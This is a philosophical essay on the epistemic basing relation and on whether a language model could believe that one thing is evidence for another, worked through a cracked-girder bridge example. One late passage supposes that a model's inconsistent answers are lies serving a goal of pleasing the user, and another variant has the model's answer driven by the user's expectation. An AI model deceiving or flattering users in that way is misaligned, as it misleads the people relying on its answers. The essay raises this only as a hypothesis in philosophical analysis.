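Suppose a detective has assessed the evidence correctly and concluded that the suspect is guilty. He then learns that someone may have put a drug in his coffee that impairs people's reasoning without their noticing. It seems that he should now stop relying on his conclusion, even though the evidence against the suspect hasn't changed and the coffee has nothing to do with the suspect's guilt. Philosophers call this *higher-order defeat*, because the evidence that undermines the belief is about how the believer formed it rather than about its subject.

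Some philosophers respond by denying that the news about the coffee defeats anything. David Christensen suggests that the detective faces a dilemma, because he ought both to give up his belief and to believe what his total evidence supports. Ye prefers an earlier view, put forward by Declan Smithies and Han van Wietmarschen, that the detective keeps his propositional justification and loses only his doxastic justification. The evidence still supports the suspect's guilt, but the detective can no longer properly base a belief on it. Ye's theory explains that this is because he is no longer justified in believing that the evidence supports the conclusion.

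A disposition to believe *p* given R would not lose its standing in the same way. If the fingerprints are a reliable sign of guilt, the drug doesn't make inferring guilt from them any less reliable. Ye considers the reply that the detective may keep the disposition but should not act on it this time, much as a generous person should not help someone in need who turns out to be a terrorist. But the obvious reason not to act on it is that he would end up with an unjustified belief, and the original question was whether and why that belief is unjustified.

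The difficulty is that the news about the coffee has to count against the support belief but not against *p*. Ye's best example is a mathematical proof. Evidence that a mathematician is drugged makes it more likely that their proof contains a mistake, but hardly makes it more likely that the theorem is false. Yet the validity of a given proof, like the truth of the theorem, doesn't depend on what anyone drank. If the detective's general knowledge about fingerprints still supports the claim that *these* fingerprints point to the suspect, the puzzle about his conclusion seems to arise again for his support belief.

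Ye could say that the support belief also loses its proper basing. That would require a further belief about support to lose its justification, and so on up to the most basic beliefs of this kind, such as the belief that modus ponens is a correct rule. Ye holds that those basic beliefs are not based on reasons and accepts that higher-order evidence can't defeat them, so it is hard to see where the defeat would begin.

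### Korcz's two routes

Conjunctive theories, which require both a cause and a support belief, face only some of the objections to causal and doxastic theories, although the Encyclopedia says they tend to be open to both sets. They have trouble with cases where someone can base a belief on a reason without meeting one of the two requirements. Lehrer's lawyer seems to lack the cause, and the customers who want pretzels lack the support belief. Ezekiel's case is much less of a problem, because his faith doesn't cause his belief about the train.

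Korcz makes the opposite choice. In *Abstract of Dr. Korcz's Ph.D. Dissertation*, either a cause that works in the appropriate fashion or a support belief with the right causal history is enough. This lets him account for both the lawyer and the pretzel cases, but he then has to deal with the spilled tea and Ezekiel cases, and most of the detail in his theory is there for that purpose.

The fuller version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concerns a person who believes *p* and currently has the reason R. (If they have forgotten R, their belief is no longer based on it.) The belief is based on R if and only if it meets at least one of two sets of conditions.

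**The causal route**

- R causes or sustains the belief, or helps to do so, through a chain that is internal to the person's thinking.
- The person has not rejected R.

**The reflective route**

- The person believes, or is directly aware, that R is a good reason to believe *p*.
- Both R and the belief that *p* are part of the causal explanation of why they have that support belief.
- R, the belief that *p*, and anything else that the support belief rests on, meet the conditions of the causal route with respect to it.
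- The person has no contrary belief about whether R is a good reason.

A causal chain is "internal" if every link in it is a belief, a perception or other reason, or an inference. Dropping a cup of tea is none of these, so in Plantinga's example the man's belief that his leg hurts is not based on his belief about Sylvia. Korcz concedes that it is hard to say exactly which events are internal, and Ye's point about neurons is an objection to this proposal.

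R doesn't have to be the belief's only cause. Two reasons might each be enough to cause a belief, just as a table with a leg at each corner and a fifth in the middle might stand on its corner legs alone or its middle leg alone. As long as neither reason causes the belief deviantly, the belief is based on both.

The condition about rejection allows people to change their reasons for a belief while keeping the belief. Korcz imagines believing that Pablo Neruda was a great poet on the grounds that all great poets are revolutionaries and Neruda was a revolutionary. Later he sees that this is a bad argument, but by then he has come to believe that everyone who wins the Nobel Prize in Literature is a great poet, and that Neruda won it. He has believed throughout that Neruda was a great poet, and he still believes that Neruda was a revolutionary, but that is no longer his reason. For Korcz, someone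 rejects a reason when they believe that it is no longer a good one and have no other belief that contradicts this. If they have contradictory views about the reason, it is unclear whether they have rejected it, and Korcz still counts it as a reason for their belief.

Ye's definition has no rule of this kind, and it may need one. A support belief might give someone the habit of moving from R to *p*, and the habit might remain after the belief is gone. Suppose Korcz's old argument about revolutionaries went on sustaining his belief after he had realized that the argument was bad. R would still be causing the belief, and would be doing so because of something he *used* to believe about support. Ye's definition doesn't settle whether a past support belief is enough for basing.

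The conditions on where the support belief comes from, which rule out Ezekiel's, are stricter than they look. An engineer usually learns that cracks in a main girder are dangerous long before she hears about a particular bridge. If that general knowledge is her support belief, neither the cracks in this girder nor her belief that this bridge is unsafe helped to cause it, so she can't use the reflective route. Korcz could say that she also forms a new belief about these cracks and this bridge. The question usually won't arise, because the cracks will have caused her belief that the bridge is unsafe and she can use the causal route. But the reflective route was meant for people who have no causal route, so it matters how many of them meet its conditions.

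Lehrer's lawyer probably can, because he already believed in his client's innocence when he found the argument, and both the belief and the argument presumably helped convince him that the argument was good.

### Mittag's criticism

Mittag (2002), in *On the Causal-Doxastic Theory of the Basing Relation*, argues that Korcz has not given good grounds for the reflective route. One of Korcz's arguments starts from the fact that people can *show* that their beliefs are justified. As Mittag reconstructs it, the argument goes roughly like this:

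- It is possible for someone to show that R justifies their belief, and for the belief to be justified on the basis of R.
- It is possible for someone to show that R justifies their belief when R has not caused it.
- So it is possible for a belief to be justified on the basis of R when R has not caused it.

The conclusion doesn't follow, just as "some swimmers are birds and some swimmers are fish" doesn't imply that something is both a bird and a fish. Perhaps whenever someone shows that R justifies their belief and the belief is based on R, R has caused the belief. Mittag tries several other readings of the first premise and finds that the argument is invalid on every plausible one.

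This argument is surprising coming from Korcz, because elsewhere he carefully distinguishes being justified, which is a state, from showing that one is justified, which is something people do. Bondy and Carter quote him on this difference in *Well-Founded Belief*. Someone can have a justified belief without having the concepts needed to defend it. And someone with an unjustified belief might discover good reasons for it under questioning, and only then begin to hold it on the basis of those reasons.

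Mittag points out that Korcz describes the remaining case, the lawyer's, before stipulating that the good argument has no causal influence on the lawyer's belief. Readers who agree that the belief is based on the argument may be tacitly assuming that the argument has started to sustain it, as good arguments usually do once someone has accepted them. Mittag also notes that someone who acquires new evidence for a belief may go on holding it only for their original reasons.

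One might reply that a lawyer who accepts the argument has a better justified belief than one who dismisses it, even if the cards cause both beliefs. Mittag doubts that basing is needed to explain this, because the lawyer who accepts the argument may simply have better propositional justification.

These replies weaken the argument for the reflective route, but they don't show that nobody ever takes it. Bondy and Carter still find it plausible that the lawyer's belief is well founded, although they think it falls short of knowledge. Mittag shows that the lawyer example is only weak evidence until everyone agrees to imagine that the argument causes nothing. When the example is described that way, Goldman's verdict that the lawyer isn't justified looks much more attractive.

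### Is the disjunctive theory ad hoc?

Another objection is that Korcz has only joined two theories together. Basing seems to be a single relation, so we would expect a single account of it, but "either a cause or a belief about reasons" looks like a list of conditions that have worked in different examples. Korcz ended his 1997 survey by saying that the remaining challenge was to show that a disjunctive account is not "utterly ad hoc".

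The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that both routes are ways of taking proper account of how a reason bears on a belief, which is what it means to base the belief on the reason. A reason can simply lead people to the belief, or they can step back and judge that the reason is a good one. On a purely causal theory this judgement would be superfluous, which is odd if the ability to evaluate beliefs helps distinguish human thinking from that of many other animals.

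This explains why both routes belong in one theory, but "taking proper account" of a reason is about as contested as basing itself. Lehrer's lawyer has in one sense taken account of the argument, because he has studied it and found it sound, but in another sense he hasn't, because he would drop his belief if the cards went against it. Anyone unsure whether the lawyer's belief is based on the argument will be just as unsure whether he has taken proper account of it.

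Gibbs describes a case in which neither the causal nor the doxastic route is available. Bayesians hold that people's degrees of confidence should obey the laws of probability, so whether a given degree of confidence is right depends on how it fits with all the others. Nobody can check this. Gibbs cites a calculation that testing just 138 propositions for logical consistency with a truth table would take more than twenty billion years, even for a system that could read each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. So nobody's confidence is caused by its fitting with everything else, and nobody judges it to be right on that ground. But the problem may lie more with Bayesian standards than with Korcz's theory, and Gibbs raises it for purely causal and purely doxastic theories too.

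### Four versions of the cracked girder

The differences between these theories are easier to see in the case of the bridge. As before, R is the fact about the girder, H the fact about the user's expectation, and *p* the claim that the bridge is unsafe. Suppose that the model believes all three, and consider four ways in which it might have come to believe *p*:

- **A.** R moves the model to its answer because the model takes R to support *p*, where this taking amounts to a belief.
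- **B.** H moves the model to its answer. The model also believes that R supports *p*, but this makes no difference to the answer, and it has no belief that H supports *p*.
- **C.** R moves the model to its answer, but the model doesn't take R to support anything.
- **D.** The model has no support belief when it answers. It acquires the belief that R supports *p* only later, in the course of explaining its answer.

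The table shows what the model's belief that *p* is based on in each variant. Any causation in these variants is of the ordinary kind and doesn't run through an accident such as a spilled cup of tea.

| Variant | Simple causal theory | Setiya | Ye | Korcz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | R | R | R | R |
| B | H | R | Nothing | H, and also R if the support belief has the right origin |
| C | R | Nothing | Nothing | R |
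| D | Whatever moved it | Nothing at first, then R | Nothing at first, then R if the new belief leads R to sustain the answer | Whatever moved it, and later also R if the support belief has the right origin |

Audi would agree with Ye about B and C. In A he would also ask whether the model is disposed to attribute its belief to R and to the support belief.

Ye holds that the model in C, which reliably concludes from cracked girders that a bridge is unsafe, has no reason for its belief, just as Joe's lateness is no reason for him to believe that he is running. Korcz requires only an internal cause, and so counts R as the model's reason.

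D suggests that the rule about origins may not exclude support beliefs that form late. A model writes its explanation from a context that contains both the inspection report and its own answer. If in doing so it comes to believe that the cracks are a good reason to think the bridge unsafe, R and the belief that *p* may well have helped to produce that support belief, as Korcz requires.

On Ye's theory, neither R nor H is the reason for which the model in B believes that the bridge is unsafe. The model believes that R supports *p*, but R didn't cause its belief. H did cause it, but the model doesn't believe that H supports *p*. H is therefore only a reason *why* the model believes *p*, and if nothing else was involved, the belief is based on nothing.

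Ye accepts the same result for wishful thinking. If Barry thinks his hopes have no bearing on his grade, then he doesn't believe that he will get an A *on the basis of* his hopes, even if they are the only cause of his belief. Ye argues that if people could base beliefs on something they thought irrelevant, they could also base them on something they thought made the belief likely to be *false*, which is hard to make sense of. The argument is not conclusive. To believe *p* is to take *p* to be true, which clashes with relying on something that seems to count against *p*, but not with relying on something that seems neutral. Someone who finds it natural to say that Barry's belief is based on his hopes can therefore say that the model's belief in B is based on H, and treat H as a bad reason instead of no reason.

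## Does the requirement ask too much, or start a regress?

According to Ye, a model that reliably concludes from cracked girders that bridges are unsafe has no reason for its conclusion unless it also believes that the cracks support that conclusion. The requirement also applies to people, and many philosophers think it is too strict. One objection is that if a belief needs a further belief about support before it can be based on anything, that further belief may need another, and so on without end. The other is that small children and dogs seem to believe things for reasons, although they have no idea what evidence is.

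### The Taking Condition

Much of this argument has taken place in the literature on inference, the process of reasoning from existing beliefs to a new one. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, describes someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that if it rained then the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. Inference requires more than the earlier beliefs causing the later one, even directly. Boghossian imagines a habitual depressive who thinks "I am having so much fun" and immediately thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought directly causes the second, but he hasn't inferred the second from the first.

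What is missing, on this view, is that the depressive doesn't take his having fun to support what he thinks next. Boghossian calls the missing element the *Taking Condition*:

> To infer a conclusion, a thinker must take the premises to support it, and must draw it because of this.

Inferring is one way of basing a belief on other beliefs, so the Taking Condition is close to the doxastic requirement. The difference is that the Taking Condition leaves open what "taking" is, while the doxastic requirement specifies belief. If taking is believing, the two face the same objections.

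One of Boghossian's arguments for the condition is that it explains why nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. Without the proof, nobody can see that the axioms support the theorem. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, adds that it would be absurd to say "Q, therefore P, but that is a bad inference". If drawing a conclusion involves taking the premises to support it, the speaker is taking back what they have just relied on. This shows that a reasoner can't sensibly *deny* that the premises support the conclusion, but a reasoner who has never considered the matter doesn't deny it.

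Boghossian relies most on an argument about responsibility. We hold people responsible for how they reason, but not for the associations that occur to them or for seeing optical illusions. He thinks the difference is that reasoning is something people do, and that taking makes it so.

### The tortoise and the list of premises

The regress comes from Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). The Tortoise accepts (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. Achilles wants him to accept (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise replies that he doesn't yet accept that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes this conditional down as C and asks him to grant it. The Tortoise does, but he doesn't accept that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true.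 Achilles writes down that conditional too, and he never reaches Z.

James Van Cleve used the same pattern in 1984 to argue against requirements like the doxastic one. Suppose that someone justifiably believes P, that P entails Q, and that they infer Q from P. The argument, which Leite quotes, goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that they are justified in believing Q only if they are also justified in believing that P entails Q.
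2. Then they must presumably also have a justified belief about how those two things bear on Q, namely that Q can't be false when P is true and entails it.
3. The same reasoning then demands another belief linking all of these to Q, and another after that.
4. So in some cases the connection between premise and conclusion must be enough by itself, whether or not the person has any belief about it.

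Leite replies that step 2 doesn't follow from step 1. The doxastic requirement is only that someone who believes Q on the basis of P must believe that P supports Q. A further requirement follows only if the support belief is itself part of the basis, and so another premise. He thinks this was Achilles's mistake. Achilles could write down the principle he was inferring by, but he should not have listed it as a premise. When someone concludes that a solution is acidic because the litmus paper turned red, their reason is the colour of the paper. They also believe that red litmus paper is good evidence of acid. They rely on that belief in treating the colour as a reason, but it isn't a second reason.

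His best evidence is which questions make sense. If someone offers P as a reason for Q, we can ask whether they really believe that P supports Q, and why. It would be very odd to then ask whether they believe that P, together with the fact that P supports Q, supports Q. That question would be sensible if they had offered both as their reasons.

This is a good reply to Van Cleve's argument, but it leaves open what makes one belief a premise and another a principle. Leite admits that a simple causal test won't separate them. Someone who stopped believing that red litmus paper indicates acid would give up their conclusion just as readily as someone who learned that the paper was blue. He says he doesn't have to explain the difference, because it is obvious in particular cases. Boghossian's objection to a similar move is that a premise just *is* a belief on which the conclusion is based, so we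 can't use the distinction to explain basing. This doesn't undermine Leite's view, since he is stating a requirement on basing and not defining it. Ye does define basing, but the distinction between triggering and structuring causes, if it holds up, provides an independent way to tell premises from principles.

### Two regresses that remain

In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies discusses two further regresses that Boghossian identified. The *ingress regress* concerns how anyone comes to have a justified support belief. If only inference could justify such a belief, that inference would need a justified support belief of its own, and so on.

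This is more a problem for doxastic justification than for basing. On Ye's theory, the tea-leaf detective's unjustified support belief is enough for basing, though not for *proper* basing.

Ye replies that the regress stops at beliefs in the most basic rules. If you ask people why they think the sun will rise tomorrow, they will say it has risen every day so far. They might support this by saying that what has been true consistently tends to go on being true, but after that they run out of reasons. Ye thinks this last belief is justified without being based on anything. One explanation is that accepting certain rules is part of what we mean by certain words, as accepting modus ponens may be part of what we mean by "if". Ye points out that this wouldn't make such beliefs based on meanings, because basing is a causal relation, and accepting modus ponens would be part of meaning what we do by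 "if", not an effect of it.

That account is fairly plausible for "if" but less so for induction. Someone who saw no reason to expect another sunrise could apparently mean the same by "sun" and "tomorrow" as everyone else. Van Cleve could also object that if a belief in modus ponens can be justified without a basis, it isn't obvious why the step from premises to conclusion couldn't be justified without that belief. So the reply makes the requirement look coherent but gives no reason to accept it.

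Leite ends the chain in a slightly different place. Xanthippe is human, and if she is human, she was born, so she was born. Anyone can see at a glance that this argument is valid. They could defend that belief with a general rule or a truth table, but they haven't yet based it on either. The doxastic requirement applies only to beliefs based on reasons, so it doesn't apply here. Leite still allows that the belief might be unjustified if they had no reasons for it. His version has the advantage of covering particular arguments, so nobody has to infer that each one is valid from a general belief about modus ponens.

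The *egress regress* is harder to stop. Suppose that someone justifiably believes both R and that R supports *p*. They still have to get from these beliefs to *p*, and that step looks like another inference. Leite answers that people can take a consideration into account without using it as a premise. But he concedes that taking it into account can't consist in a further representation that the support belief is relevant, since that representation would need another. The explanation then has to rest on the person's *abilities* to recognize what bears on what and to change their beliefs accordingly.

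This stops the regress, but it raises the question of why abilities weren't enough from the start. Leite answers that someone whose abilities always operated blindly, without producing conscious beliefs about reasons, would not be responsible for what they believed. That may be true, but it requires only that people sometimes have such beliefs, not that they have one for every reason.

Boghossian tried to explain taking as rule-following, which led to a similar problem. Following the rule "answer every email at once" seems to involve noticing that an email has arrived and concluding that one must answer it, which is an inference. He was left treating rule-following as something nobody can analyse further. Wright (2012) agreed that the Taking Condition rules out explaining reasoning by processes below the level of the person, but concluded that the condition should be dropped.

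According to Smithies, Boghossian later held that taking is an *intuition*, a conscious impression that the premises support the conclusion. Intuitions don't need justification, so this would stop the regress. But Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, describes Tom, who believes that certain spots on people's faces are a demon's mark and that people who have them will soon die. Tom sees the spots on Bob and concludes that Bob will soon die. The spots are a symptom of advanced disease, so Tom is right that they are evidence for his conclusion, and it seems to him that they are. His conclusion is still unjustified, because he isn't justified in taking the spots to support it. If taking were an intuition, which can't be justified or unjustified, it would be hard to say what Tom had done wrong.

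### Toddlers and dogs

Luke is playing hide-and-seek with Drew and sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree. He thinks that Drew wouldn't have left it there if Drew were hiding behind that tree, and concludes that Drew must be behind the hedge. Boghossian uses this example to raise a difficulty for doxastic accounts of taking, because Luke is clearly reasoning but may well not have the concept of one belief justifying another. Smithies considers even younger reasoners, such as a toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" Pet dogs also seem to know who is at the door.

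Leite accepts that two-year-olds and dogs can't meet the requirement, but he doesn't see why they should be able to. He thinks adults' greater abilities can give their beliefs a standing that toddlers' beliefs can't have. This is convincing about responsibility, since nobody blames a dog for forming a belief too hastily. But Leite also holds that nothing is your reason unless you regard it as one, which implies that the toddler doesn't believe that her father is home *for the reason that* the door opened. Perhaps toddlers have a simpler kind of basing, but then Leite would need to explain why adults don't often rely on it too.

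Ye thinks that the requirement is easier to meet than it looks, for three reasons:

- **Nobody needs the word "evidence".** It would be enough to think that one thing makes another likely, or that if the door opens then Dad is home. The "if" version is doubtful, though. As Leite observes, R can support *p* strongly even when R is true and *p* is false, so "R supports *p*" doesn't mean "if R then *p*".
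- **The awareness need not be a thought.** Ye borrows this suggestion from Paul Moser. People can hear that a tune has changed key without having the concept of a key, and in the same way they might be aware of how R bears on *p* without thinking *that* it does. But Ye's account of proper basing needs something that can be justified or unjustified, and Ye only presumes that this kind of awareness can be.
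- **The belief can be dispositional.** People believe many things that are not on their minds. But we have to distinguish a belief someone already has from one they would form if asked. Boghossian gives the example of the belief that Bach didn't write down his compositions on watermelon rinds, which philosophers disagree about whether you held before you read this sentence. On Ye's theory the support belief has to set up the step from R to *p*, so it must be there when the step happens.

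Some children will still fail to meet the requirement, and Ye accepts that their beliefs are not properly based on anything. Suppose a two-year-old sees a tree and believes that it is there, but his brain registers no general connection between experience and the world. Ye thinks that his experience then merely causes his belief, much as Joe's being late for class causes him to believe that he is running. The comparison seems unfair, because the child's experience presents the tree that he comes to believe is there, whereas being late doesn't present Joe with anything about whether he is running. Smithies reports that Boghossian exempts perception from the Taking Condition on roughly this ground. The exemption doesn't cover the toddler at the door, because hearing a door open isn't the same as its seeming that Dad is home.

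### Inference without taking

Smithies concludes that people can infer without representing, in any way, that their premises support their conclusion. In one of his examples, rain is forecast for tomorrow, and you go to bed wondering whether your friend will cancel your bike ride. When you wake up, you know that they will. You have drawn on what you know about your friend without thinking about it. Boghossian could call this a sudden intuition that your knowledge happened to cause. But you wouldn't know that your friend would cancel if you had only guessed how they feel about rain, so your old beliefs seem to justify the new one as well as cause it.

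Smithies grants that reflective adults usually have standing beliefs about support when they reason, but he doubts that these beliefs always guide the reasoning. To find out whether some premises support a conclusion, people often suppose that the premises are true and see what they would then conclude. In that case they believe that the premises support the conclusion *because* they are ready to make the inference. This is awkward for Ye, who needs the support belief to explain why R leads to *p*. It shows that having a support belief and making the matching inference is not enough for basing on Ye's theory, though it doesn't show that support beliefs usually arise in this way.

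Inference is also only one kind of basing. A child can choose chocolate ice cream because she likes it, or be sad because she has lost a toy, without representing these things as reasons. Smithies asks why basing should require taking something to be a reason in inference if it doesn't in those cases. Audi would need to answer this, because he restricts his requirement to beliefs that rest on other beliefs.

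Smithies also asks us to suppose that the depressive *does* take his having fun to show that the world is full of suffering, and that this leads him by association to believe that he is the King of Spain. That is not an inference. But if association can produce that belief, it can also produce the belief that the world is full of suffering, and then he has taken his premise to support his conclusion without inferring one from the other. This shows that taking isn't enough unless it works in the right way, which Boghossian admits, but not that taking is unnecessary. Since Smithies doubts that anyone can analyse inference, he has no account of how the toddler differs from the depressive.

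### A rule built into the mind

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, do offer such an account. They think inferences and associations change in different ways. If you learned that bananas are really red, and that all the yellow ones you had seen were part of an elaborate prank, you would stop inferring that something is yellow from its being a banana. Evidence doesn't break an association; to break one, you have to keep encountering one of the associated things without the other.

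On their account, a mind has a rule *built into its architecture* when thoughts that fit the rule's first part lead, other things being equal, to a thought that fits its second part. For an inference, the rule must concern the structure of the thoughts and not their subject matter. A mind with modus ponens built in will go from "*p*" and "if *p* then *q*" to "*q*", whatever *p* and *q* are about. It doesn't need to represent the rule, so it avoids the regress in which the Tortoise keeps asking Achilles to write down another premise.

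Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues which suggests that people's minds work like this. The participants saw a sentence of the form "if *p* then *q*" for 2.5 seconds, and then *p* for 50 milliseconds, hidden between other images so that they didn't notice it. This made *q* easier to process. When the hidden sentence was *q*, *p* did not become easier to process, although an association would be expected to work in both directions.

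They argue that having such a rule built in is enough for *implicit* taking. *Explicit* taking also requires a disposition to endorse the step, which they understand as a disposition to think "*p*, therefore *q*". A logician who has come to reject modus ponens might still find herself following it. She would then implicitly but not explicitly take her premises to support her conclusions.

Boghossian objects to views of this kind that any transition could be hard-wired. A creature's mind could jump straight from the axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem without the creature having any idea why. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can partly answer this. They deny that a hard-wired step from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" is an inference, because it depends on what the thoughts are about, and a rule about this particular theorem would depend on that too. But their account would count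 a step as an inference if it followed a purely logical rule, even one far too complicated for the creature to understand, and Boghossian could use that example instead.

A built-in rule also replaces less of the support belief than it may seem to. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that someone who infers that apples are coloured from the fact that they are red must also think that if something is red, it is coloured. By the same reasoning, an engineer who infers that a bridge is unsafe must think that if its main girder is cracked, it is unsafe. The architecture takes care of modus ponens, but she has to represent the danger of cracks, and she uses it as a premise. Leite's belief about litmus paper would then be a premise after all. (They set questions of justification aside, so they don't say whether an inference of this kind would give her a *justified* belief.)

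### Using what one thinks

In *What the tortoise should do*, Lisa Miracchi Titus and J. Adam Carter argue that theories of basing face the same dilemma repeatedly. Some theories describe basing in general terms, such as one state's causing another. These theories count a step as basing even when it is produced by what Titus and Carter call a "widget", a mechanism that turns one belief into another without the person's having any view of how the two are connected. Other theories require the person to have something more, such as a support belief or a rule. But if this addition simply causes the step, it is part of another widget. If the person has to see how it bears on the step, the theory must explain that seeing, and the regress starts again.

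Titus and Carter ask Leite what his background belief does if it isn't a premise. The same question applies to Ye's view, since a structuring cause could also be a widget. The person who was delighted to know that heat makes people perspire seems to have had a structuring cause of that kind.

They blame the dilemma on three assumptions that philosophers rarely examine. The first is that we can say what basing is without saying what *kind* of causal process it is. The second is that to say what something is, we must say what produces it, but we can understand that a thermostat is a device for regulating temperature without knowing whether it controls a gas heater or an electric one. The third is that we can describe mental processes without mentioning what would count as doing them well.

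Titus and Carter say that without these assumptions, we can understand basing a belief that *p* on R as using R, which one already thinks, in aiming to know that *p*. Basing the belief *properly* means doing this competently. They compare this to the gymnast Simone Biles crossing a balance beam. She constantly shifts her weight in response to what it takes to stay on, but she doesn't need a separate thought about what it takes. Similarly, taking R to support *p* is part of *how* someone forms the belief. So the Tortoise should stop collecting premises and use A and B to come to know Z.

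This is probably the best available description of the abilities that Leite had to appeal to, and it does not start a regress. But "using what one thinks" is not much clearer than "basing", and Titus and Carter accept that there may be no more precise answer in cases of irrational basing. Their theory is also no longer doxastic, because they keep Leite's idea that people must regard their reasons as reasons but deny that this requires a further belief.

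### What could count as taking

How much a machine needs to take R as supporting *p* depends on which of the states below is enough. They are listed from most to least demanding, judged mainly by how much the thinker has to represent about support. Items 1 to 4 require at least a rudimentary concept of support, and only the first two are beliefs. The list leaves out a bare habit of going from R to *p*, like Joe's, because Boghossian, Ye, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum all deny that it is enough.

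1. **A conscious belief that R supports *p*.** The thinker asks what follows from R and draws the conclusion in light of the answer. Boghossian thinks that people do this more often than it is now fashionable to admit.
2. **A standing belief that R supports *p*.** The thinker has the belief but needn't have it in mind at the time. Ye accepts this as long as the belief explains why R leads to *p*.
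3. **An intuition that R supports *p*.** It seems to the thinker that R supports *p*, whether or not they believe it. This is Boghossian's later view, and Tom's belief about the spots is a problem for it.
4. **A readiness to think "R, therefore *p*".** The thinker may never actually have the thought. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count this as explicit taking when it accompanies a built-in rule.
5. **An awareness of how R bears on *p*, without the thought that it does.** This is Moser's suggestion, which Ye adopts for people who don't explicitly represent the connection.
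6. **Skill in using R to find out whether *p*.** Titus and Carter think that this is what taking really is, and Leite's appeal to abilities comes close to it.
7. **A built-in rule that leads from thoughts with one structure to thoughts with another.** Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call this implicit taking, while Boghossian denies that it is taking at all, because the thinker need not approve of the step.

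## Could a language model believe that one thing supports another?

Strictly read, a doxastic theory requires a *belief* that R supports *p*. A skill at using R, or a built-in rule that leads from R to *p*, isn't enough. In the bridge case, the model would have to believe that cracks in a main girder are a sign that a bridge is unsafe. Engineering textbooks are full of claims like that, but even if we grant that language models have ordinary beliefs about girders and bridges, they might still lack support beliefs. Some of the arguments for ascribing beliefs to models don't extend to support beliefs, and one of the objections applies to support beliefs in particular.

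### From ordinary beliefs to support beliefs

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make the boldest argument. In a passage quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), they call ChatGPT "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". As Millière and Buckner explain the argument, people can reliably tell when someone has answered a question, and by the same standards they can tell that a chatbot has. Answering only makes sense if the answerer has beliefs and intentions, so anyone who is justified in saying that a model answers questions is also justified in ascribing both to it.

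If this works for ordinary beliefs, it seems to work for support beliefs, since people can ask a model whether cracks are evidence of danger and get an answer. But it may ascribe too many support beliefs. In variant C of the bridge case, the cracks move the model to its answer although it doesn't take them to support anything. That model might cite the report just as readily as a model that does take the cracks as support, and people following ordinary practice would treat the two alike. Cappelen and Dever could reply that further questions would reveal the difference.

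Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) are more cautious in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. They think the evidence that models represent the world is strong, but they leave open whether models act stably enough to have beliefs and desires. Slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's behaviour, and they consider this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs.

Inconsistency between conversations seems to be a particular problem for support beliefs. A model might tell an engineer that a layman's expectation is no evidence about a bridge, and then tell the layman that his instincts are worth taking seriously. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. Support beliefs could then be real but short-lived, though they would be hard to check, because a researcher who asked the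 model in a new conversation would be asking a different agent. The second is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its varying answers are lies. In that case, what it tells the layman is poor evidence that it believes his instincts count.

Some of the best behavioural evidence now comes from coding agents, which are models that write software with access to files, editors and tests. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how these agents divide a task into parts, run tests and revise their work when something fails. They interpret this in terms of beliefs about the code, but it also looks like evidence of support beliefs. An agent that chooses one test out of many, and rewrites a function when the test fails, behaves as if it takes the result to bear on whether the function works. A habit could produce the same behaviour in familiar cases, so it would be stronger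 evidence if the agent devised a new test for an unfamiliar fault.

To avoid the dispute about minds, Chalmers (2025) proposes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers look for "generalized propositional attitudes", which resemble beliefs and goals but don't require a mind. Even a thermostat might have them, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. The proposal makes it easier to attribute beliefs to a system, but it helps much less with support beliefs. A thermostat turns on the heating when the reading is low, but nothing in it represents the reading as evidence about the room.

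Chalmers would like researchers to build a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. He also imagines a "reason log", which would link an earlier attitude to a later one whenever the earlier one played a substantial role in forming it. These links are causal, so a reason log would connect the cracks to the conclusion both in variant A, where the model takes the cracks to support its answer, and in variant C, where it doesn't. To tell the variants apart, someone would have to find "cracks are a sign of danger" listed in the thought log.

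Some sceptics think that ascribing any beliefs to models is a category error, or at best a useful fiction. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, have a narrower objection, which is interesting even if we grant that models have ordinary beliefs. They argue that a false belief is defective, whereas nothing is wrong with imagining something false. Training on text alone gives a model's internal states the job of predicting text, and a false representation could do that job well. So a model with no other training has no beliefs. But people can also train a model by rewarding truthful answers, which can give its internal states the job of being true.

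Rewards of this kind are usually given for answers. Suppose that raters reward a model for correctly saying which bridges are unsafe. An accurate representation of what cracks indicate would help it do this, but so would an inaccurate one that happened to produce the right answers. On Hofweber and colleagues' reasoning, the model's representation that the bridge is unsafe would then have the function of being true, while its representation that cracks support this would only have the function of being useful. This difference would disappear if raters also marked the model down for bad explanations, or asked it directly what is evidence for what. The objection therefore doesn't rule out support beliefs, but it suggests that they depend on details of training that ordinary beliefs don't.

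Millière and Buckner conclude that the case for models reasoning is "somewhat tenuous" on demanding accounts of reasoning, such as Boghossian's. They conclude this partly because it is controversial whether models have beliefs at all, a reason that no longer applies once we grant that they do. They find the evidence more encouraging on less demanding accounts. In one experiment, a model trained on simple programs learned to trace variables in a way that worked whatever the variables were. But this ability is closer to a built-in rule than to a belief that one thing supports another.

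### Four standards for a support belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as standards for deciding whether a model's internal state is belief-like, each of which the state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. They look inside the model because its behaviour is limited, while researchers can read and alter all of its activations. Their main tool is the *probe*, a small separate program trained to read a property off the activations. Most of their examples are plain claims, such as that Paris is in France. A claim that one thing supports another is harder to test in several ways.

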